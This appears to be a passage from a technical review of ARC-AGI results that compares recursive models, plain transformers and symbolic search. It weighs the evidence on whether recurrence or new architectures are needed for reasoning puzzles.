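In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) analyzed a trained Tiny Recursive Model that scored about 40%. Voting over 1,000 transformed versions of each puzzle accounted for 10.75 percentage points of that score. Accuracy was already 38.25% after the first recursion step, and later steps raised it only to 40.5%. When they gave the model the wrong ID for each puzzle, it solved none of them.

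Plain transformers soon reached similar scores. In 2026 the independent researcher mvakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, described an eight-layer transformer that trained for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. Its score depended most on two features of its input, a position encoding that represents the layout of the grids and a separate learned code for each puzzle. Without either one, the score fell to 24%.

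In *arc tiny transformer models*, another plain design with 50 million weights scored 9.0% before any test-time training and 47.75% afterwards, though the higher score also used many transformed copies and allowed two answers. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (2026) treated the grids as pictures and reached 60.4% with a standard image transformer.

All the models in the next table trained on examples from the test puzzles.

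| Model | Repeats its layers? | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|
| HRM | Yes | 41% |
| TRM | Yes | 44.6% |
| mvakde's transformer | No | 44% |
| *arc tiny transformer models* | No | 47.75% |
| *ARC Is a Vision Problem* | No | 60.4% |

The table shows that a model can reach these scores without recurrence, but not that recurrence is useless, because the models also differ in data, size and scoring rules.

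*Universal Reasoning Model* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made a better-controlled comparison. With the same puzzle data and amount of computation, a looped model with four layers scored 40.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and an ordinary transformer with 32 separate layers scored 23.75%. This is probably the best evidence for looping on these puzzles. However, another ordinary transformer with the same computation but fewer, wider layers scored zero, which suggests that the ordinary models weren't well tuned. mvakde's ordinary transformer scored 44%, far above 23.75%, although it used different data and training methods.

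Looping may help mainly because the data is so limited. A large network can memorise 1,000 puzzles, while a small one that reuses its weights has to learn a more general solution. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that four layers did worse than two on hard Sudoku puzzles and suspects the same explanation, but offers no theory to support it. *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026) found that too many separate weights led to memorisation and too few left the model unable to learn enough. If this explanation is right, looping should matter less for a language model trained on trillions of tokens.

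Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, show that small details of a recurrent design can affect performance. They replaced TRM's separate draft and notes with a single memory, in which some parts change quickly and others slowly, and read the answer only from the slow parts. With the same data, number of weights and computation, this scored 3.8 points higher than TRM on hard Sudokus and 8.4 points higher on a set of pencil puzzles. A cruder single-memory version solved over 99% of its training Sudokus but at most 57.4% of the test ones. The test puzzles were of the same kinds as the training puzzles, so these experiments tested overfitting rather than performance under distribution shift.

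HRM also improved without a new architecture. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) raised its score on the hard Sudokus from 54.5% to 96.9% by varying the training data, slightly changing the inputs to get more attempts at each puzzle, and combining several trained versions of the model.

### Symbolic search and fresh contexts

Other proposals leave the network's layers unchanged and modify the system around them. Symbolic AI uses explicit rules and programs instead of trained weights, and a neuro-symbolic system combines the two. Case and Danger built AlexNot, a program with no neural network, to see how far symbolic search can go by itself (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*).

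AlexNot searches for a program that turns the first grid of each example pair into the second. It starts with simple candidates, alters and recombines the better ones, and favors short programs that explain the examples. If the second grid in every pair is a mirror image of the first, for example, "reflect the grid" is a better explanation than a list of the changed cells. People can read and check the resulting program.

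AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger then combined it with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 competition, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. NVARC had won with about 24%, so AlexNot probably solved some puzzles that NVARC missed. But the two leaderboard results came from different runs, so AlexNot may not account for the whole increase. The 13.33% and 31.53% scores come from different sets of puzzles, so the difference between them doesn't measure what NVARC added.

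These results support combining the two methods, as Case and Danger recommend, but they don't show that neural networks need a new internal design. The neural part was an existing system, and AlexNot ran beside it. Leading language models also score far higher on ARC-AGI-2, at much greater cost.

Resetting the context during a chain of thought, as Golikov and colleagues recommend, is a similar case. They suggest that a model could either clear its old working or hand each step to a separate agent with a fresh context. The second option needs only a different harness, but it is unclear how to divide the work. An agent with too little context may lack a fact it needs, and one with too much has the original problem.

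### The argument over transformers

Gary Marcus makes the broadest case for a different architecture, based on the training distribution argument. He has long argued for neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Case and Danger write that this combination "might unlock fluid intelligence for AI", meaning the ability to solve unfamiliar problems efficiently.

Defenders of recurrent designs usually make a narrower claim. Merrill and colleagues call hybrids "a fundamental way to obtain more expressive models that scale better during pretraining". Gao and colleagues attribute the success of looped models on reasoning puzzles to recurrence itself rather than to the elaborate features other researchers have added.

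mvakde replies that "there aren't enough ablations to prove this", an ablation being a test that removes one part of a system to see what it contributed. Some comparisons that seem to favour recurrence are also uneven. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, the ordinary transformer used much less computation per answer than the recurrent models. The paper openly describes it as a check on the effect of recurrence and not as an equal competitor.

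The other main reply is that language models have improved. In 2023 GPT-4 struggled to add in base nine, but by late 2026 the leading models had nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-3. If all of them are ordinary transformers with a chain of thought, much of what looked like a limit of the architecture was a limit of training or of the harness.

The companies that make the leading closed models don't disclose their architectures. Several open-weight families, including Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5, Kimi Linear and Nemotron-H, mix attention with recurrent layers, and some closed models may do the same. We therefore can't tell from the closed models' success whether a pure transformer is enough.

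The comparison between harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 avoids this difficulty. Whatever GPT-6 Astra's design, the network was the same in both tests.
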